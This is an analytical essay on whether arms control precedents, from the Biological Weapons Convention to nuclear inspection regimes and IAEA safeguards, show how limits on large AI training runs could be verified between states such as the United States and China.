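Scharre and Lamberth brought the Convention into the debate on military AI as an example of success, first in their CNAS report of October 2022 and then in an article adapted from it. The article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), argues that bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and land mines have worked partly because they forbid the weapon in all circumstances, which makes the rule easy to understand. It also lists the biological ban among those that states adopted before a weapon was in wide use. The CNAS report argues that arms control can succeed without formal verification, and cites the Convention's provision for states to take complaints to the Security Council. Because the article is adapted from the report, the two represent one team's reading and do not show how researchers on AI training saw the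 case.

That verdict is reasonable if success means that countries have not used biological weapons against one another. CBW Events also gives the Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But CNAS counts restraint in development and production as well as in use, and the Soviet Union showed no restraint in developing or producing them. The report acknowledges that even the most successful bans have had violators, but it does not discuss how large the Soviet violation was. It also says that chemical and nuclear weapons may need formal verification because states can develop them in secret, yet biological weapons are at least as easy to hide.

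Lamberth and Scharre's own theory explains why the biological weapons ban is a poor model for AI, despite its success. They find that bans succeed most often when the weapon is not especially valuable. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them, so most governments gave up little by renouncing them. Lamberth and Scharre say that many militaries, by contrast, regard AI as "game-changing." The two consider the ability to verify essential to the long-term success of any AI agreement, so they do not propose to copy the Convention's lack of inspections.

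### Would an unverified AI rule bind only the honest?

The strongest form of the warning from the biological case is that a rule without verification may bind only those who would have behaved well anyway. Suppose two governments agree to cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and neither can check the other. If one complies and the other secretly trains a model with five times as much compute, the first falls behind without knowing it. Even if both comply, each may come to suspect the other, as Alibek suspected the United States, and start cheating for what it considers defensive reasons.

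The history supports this, with one qualification. Nixon had already decided that the United States did not need biological weapons, so the country was not tricked into disarming by the treaty. A government that gave up a valuable AI project in exchange for an unverified promise would take a bigger risk.

The usual reply is that training a large model has a physical footprint that biology lacks. Lamberth and Scharre call chips "a controllable physical resource." They add that controls can work even if some chips get through, because a violator needs a large number of them. A single stolen vial of a pathogen can be grown into a stockpile, so in this respect AI training resembles chemistry more than biology.

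| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a violator needs | Tonnes of material for use in battle | A small culture and time to grow it | About 4,800 H100-class chips for sixty days, for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Can the product multiply? | No | Yes, it grows | Yes, anyone with access can copy the weights |
| Lawful use of the same equipment | Plastics, dyes and pesticides | Vaccines and medicines | Permitted training and customer service |

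The reply is sound about production, but the Soviet program also occupied large sites, some of which American satellites had photographed. The United States had no right to go in and find out what the buildings were for. A data center raises the same difficulty, since its size does not reveal what its chips are computing. Its visibility makes verification possible, but inspections are still needed. A treaty that relied on the visibility of data centers and left inspections for later would repeat the mistake of the 1972 convention.

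The reply also holds only if dangerous models still need many chips. Lamberth and Scharre recognize that better training methods could change this. If a few dozen chips became enough, inspectors would be looking for something as small and ordinary as the plant in Nevada.

The condition no longer holds once a model exists. Its weights are easy to copy and run, so they are more like a bacterial culture than like uranium. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers, leaked onto a public message board. Lamberth and Scharre therefore want export controls on some trained models as well as on chips, and strict security rules for the companies that train the models.

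## Does the nuclear record show that states would accept AI inspections?

The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001, but it had already let Soviet officers inspect its missile bases. Nuclear cases like this make Baker optimistic that rules on large-scale AI training could be verified, provided two preparations come first.

### Eleven pressures, reduced to three

Baker found eleven demands that governments made when they negotiated nuclear inspections. Governments wanted verification to be effective and inspectors to treat states alike. They also wanted to protect secrets, limit costs and disruption, avoid weakening their defenses, keep their industries competitive, have rules they could comply with, respect privacy, avoid passing new laws, satisfy influential individuals, and preserve national sovereignty.

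Some of these demands led to large concessions. START I let either side suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A similar clause in an AI treaty could suspend inspections for long enough to complete a sixty-day training run. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants.

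For AI, Baker expects three main obstacles. He thinks the other pressures are less likely to cause serious trouble, or that the two preparations will deal with them.

| Obstacle | What states accepted in nuclear arms control | What AI would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and security | Reporting the locations of nuclear plants and missile bases, and letting inspectors near secret equipment | Ways to check chips without exposing data or software |
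| Direct costs | About 2,900 IAEA inspections a year, with interruptions to production | Affordable checks on chips, and rules limited to large-scale training |
| Lack of precedents and legal powers | Limited inspection systems that governments later widened | A first, incomplete system that governments can easily extend |

The first two rows make up his first preparation, and the last row is the second. He calls an obstacle manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system despite a similar or greater obstacle, and the system then performed well.

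His best example on secrecy comes from New START. During an inspection, the host opened the front of a missile but put soft covers over the objects inside, so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. This shows that a government will let a rival stand next to its most secret equipment. But the treaty required only a count, which the covers did not prevent. Inspectors of AI chips would need to know what the chips had computed, and nobody has yet developed a way to reveal this while hiding a company's secrets.

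Baker estimates that nuclear inspections cost the world economy about 0.002 percent of its output by interrupting power production. His estimate for AI is 0.006 percent, even assuming that AI chips produce all of the world's economic output and that examining one chip puts a hundred out of use for a day. He counts anything less than ten times the nuclear figure as roughly similar, which is generous, but both figures are tiny. The logging and storage costs that Shavit describes are more likely to cause objections.

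### How inspection rights grew

Baker's second preparation rests mainly on the gradual growth of nuclear inspections. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they expanded to all declared nuclear facilities in a state, and in the 1990s many states let the agency look for undeclared ones. Baker quotes an IAEA history, according to which governments would once have regarded unannounced inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty." The United States and the Soviet Union likewise began by monitoring each other with satellites, then let inspectors see their intermediate-range missiles, and later their long-range ones.

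The IAEA could adopt some new inspection technology by majority vote, but wider access for inspectors needed approval from national legislatures, which took years longer and never came in some states. Baker therefore wants an AI inspectorate to start with flexible powers. He acknowledges a worry raised in the original safeguards talks, that governments could use such flexibility to weaken inspections as well as strengthen them.

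Inspection rights have also shrunk. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which had no verification measures of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I expired. New START restored inspections in a reduced form, but it has expired too.

The IAEA's largest expansion followed the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991. If governments also wait for a scandal before giving an AI inspectorate more power, the delay could do more damage, because inspectors could dismantle Iraq's unfinished program but could not recall copies of a model.

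### Why past success may not carry over

For each obstacle, Baker compares AI with the nuclear system that faced the most similar one. New START let inspectors come close to warheads, but it involved two countries and eighteen inspections a year. The IAEA carries out far more inspections, mostly in civilian plants. An AI treaty between rivals might need frequent inspections of data centers that also do military work, and neither nuclear system shows that states would accept inspections that are both frequent and close to military secrets.

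Negotiators could fail even if each of the three obstacles is manageable on its own. If they had an independent 80 percent chance of overcoming each one, they would have only a 51 percent chance of overcoming all three. In practice the obstacles interact, and easing one can make another worse. Repeating a training run on a trusted cluster protects secrets but uses expensive computing, while limiting the rules to save money leaves more activity unchecked.

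The choice of cases also favors optimism. Baker's test counts an obstacle as manageable only if states adopted a system that faced it, so it leaves out negotiations that failed. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The two governments eventually agreed to a treaty that did not ban underground tests. Baker's test also leaves out the biological weapons protocol.

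Even the successful systems have had few hard tests. Baker notes that neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. He regards this as some evidence that both sides thought inspections would catch a major violation, but it also leaves the systems untested against one. Nuclear inspectors also accept delays that would be too long for AI training runs. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol.

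Finally, governments already had a vivid reason to fear nuclear weapons. A retired diplomat who helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty recalled that serious talks began only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Baker says states are probably less willing to accept expensive verification for AI, at least until the dangers of AI seem more pressing.

He argues only that verification need not be what makes an AI treaty impossible, so these objections do not refute him. He does not claim that states will want a treaty, and he mentions partisan obstruction, international tension and fast technical change among the other reasons talks could fail.

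### Assurance and exposure

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement could leave both sides better off. They argue that fear of cheating is not a sufficient answer, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors see enough. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race.

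In their model, inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

A simplified example shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose a government would gain 60 points by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, because the expected gain (0.4 × 60) then equals the expected loss (0.6 × 40). Suppose also that inspections certain to catch cheating would give the inspecting side a military advantage worth 80 points, and that this advantage would shrink in proportion to the chance of detection. If the inspecting side values the agreement at 60 points, it will be tempted to break it once the chance of detection exceeds 75 percent, because 0.75 × 80 is 60. Inspections with a 60 to 75 percent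 chance of detection would therefore suit both sides.

| Situation | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating | Highest chance the host can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 percent | 75 percent | Yes |
| The sites hold more secrets, so full exposure is worth 120 points | 60 percent | 50 percent | No |
| Successful cheating is worth 160 points | 80 percent | 75 percent | No |
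| Cheating is worth 160 points, but better methods cut the value of exposure to 50 | 80 percent | 100 percent | Yes |

The full model also includes repeated bargaining and weapons programs that may fail. It implies that if inspections revealed no militarily useful information, the two sides could always make a deal by making inspections thorough enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it could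 not accept them on its own territory. The second round succeeded after American negotiators asked for access to one production site and for the use of a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Iraq's later dispute with inspectors shows that governments can easily misread a refusal. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed searches of his palaces because he feared the United States would use the information to overthrow him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. Similarly, a government that kept inspectors out of an AI data center might be hiding a violation or only its military work.

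The historical evidence shows convincingly that fear of spying affected these talks, but it is harder to say how many agreements that fear prevented. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much spending the conflict between assurance and exposure caused.

### Where AI falls between missiles and microbes

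*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. Daley uses its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognize and separate from civilian industry, unlike a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

He places large AI clusters between the two because they are easy to see but may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. His comparison is useful, but where AI falls also depends on what inspectors check. Counting chips is closer to counting missiles, but inspectors who need to find out what the chips computed have a task closer to inspecting a vaccine plant.

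Checking training runs also carries a risk that missile inspections did not, because an inspector who gained access to a model's weights might be able to copy them. The inspecting government would then have the model that the treaty was meant to control, whereas a missile inspector could learn about a missile but not take it.

Baker's first preparation is essentially a plan to reduce this exposure, as in the last row of the table. The information barriers developed for warheads had the same purpose. Harack and colleagues also expect early research to reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. But in 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, so Baker's 2023 conclusion still depends on unfinished technology.

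### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley thinks that solving one verification problem can worsen another. He imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a compute limit in advance and allow monitoring of it. A government afraid of spying would restrict the data it hands over, making the other side less sure of its compliance. Opponents of the treaty would use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which would require more intrusive monitoring and renew the fear of spying.

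Better AI could speed up this cycle. Software that detects a forbidden training run may also reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments from harmless-looking reports of chip use, especially if those reports are combined with satellite images and job advertisements. The other side can store the reports and analyze them years later with better software, so a government has to consider what its data might reveal later as well as now.

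Daley takes a precedent from Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban debates. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but the method's usefulness depends on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban could assume the best conditions for cheating and argue that nobody could verify the treaty. Opponents of a compute limit could do the same with every imaginable way to hide a training run.

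Daley proposes that negotiators design monitoring so that the inspected side can verify exactly what information leaves the site. He also wants independent experts to test possible ways of cheating and publish how certain their results are. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty later used. AI researchers would have to work much faster. Daley expects such measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

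His account is plausible, but nobody knows how strong the cycle would be because there is no AI inspection system to observe. The INF negotiators escaped it by asking for less, which they could do because a missile's type was enough to show whether it was legal. AI negotiators could try the same by limiting the number of chips or requiring notice of large training runs, and leaving out rules on data and training methods. Such a treaty would expose fewer secrets but restrict less of what makes a model dangerous.

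### Is the IAEA the right model?

The 2023 calls for an "IAEA for AI" were modeled on a worldwide agency. Lamberth and Scharre observed that year that private companies do most AI development, for countless civilian purposes, and that arms control is easier when an agreement needs fewer countries. Both observations count against that model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires only the others to accept comprehensive safeguards. An AI agency that followed this pattern would inspect most of the world but might exempt the military programs of the countries with the largest models.

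Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against having the IAEA inspect AI. They argue that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors can often identify a substance. They also argue that the rules would need constant revision because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. They want a new organization that would involve industry as the OPCW does and monitor continuously as the test-ban network does.

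The proposed design draws partly on the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International inspectors carry out 47.4 percent of the mechanisms in treaties with many members, compared with 4.9 percent in two-party treaties. These percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms in the first group and 3 of 61 in the second. International inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors.

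The database suggests that an agreement between only the United States and China would probably use American and Chinese inspectors, and that the parties to a wider agreement would have good reason to create an inspectorate. It cannot show which arrangement works better, because it records what treaties provide for and contains no failed negotiations. Its classifications also need checking. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means are in two-party treaties, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is open to every state, also has one.

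Another team at the Centre's workshop, Wan, Miars and colleagues, asked in *Trust but Quantify* whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification. They used the Centre's ranking of 31 agreements, which scores each from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START and the INF Treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. The team attributes the high scores mainly to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other.

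This explanation fits the missile treaties but not the 2015 deal with Iran, which ranked fourth with a score of 48.82 even though Iran had no right to inspect the countries it negotiated with. The scores are also rough because the team chose the weights. The biological convention, which has no inspectors, scored higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets members inspect one another's stations. The finding about symmetry may still apply to AI, because the United States and China would each want to protect their own companies and monitor the other country. If one gained a large lead, it would have less reason to accept inspections.

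### What governments and companies were asking for in late 2026

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports. Baker suggests that members of an inspection treaty could use export controls to protect their competitiveness, but China is unlikely to join if members keep such controls against it.

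The US and China agreed on a new dialogue in 2026. In their September announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention inspections or verification. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

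Bessent later said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This concerns the problem Mittelsteadt studied in 2021, whether a person or a machine controls a weapon. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and inspectors would need a text to check compliance against. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

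Some analysts prefer a dialogue without verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control deal. This is a reasonable way to start preventing accidents, because each government would benefit from good safety tests whatever the other did. It would not be enough for a limit on training, because a government that complied could fall behind one that cheated. Poor relations do not rule out a stronger agreement later, and War on the Rocks notes that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods.

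AI companies have gone further than the two governments in agreeing to outside evaluation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development and for governments to cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, he also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

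Embedded evaluators would be a form of verification, since outsiders could check a company's claims about its own models. But the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on evaluators whom an American company had invited in. They could still help with Baker's second preparation by giving companies practice in working with outsiders, as trial inspections did for the chemical industry.
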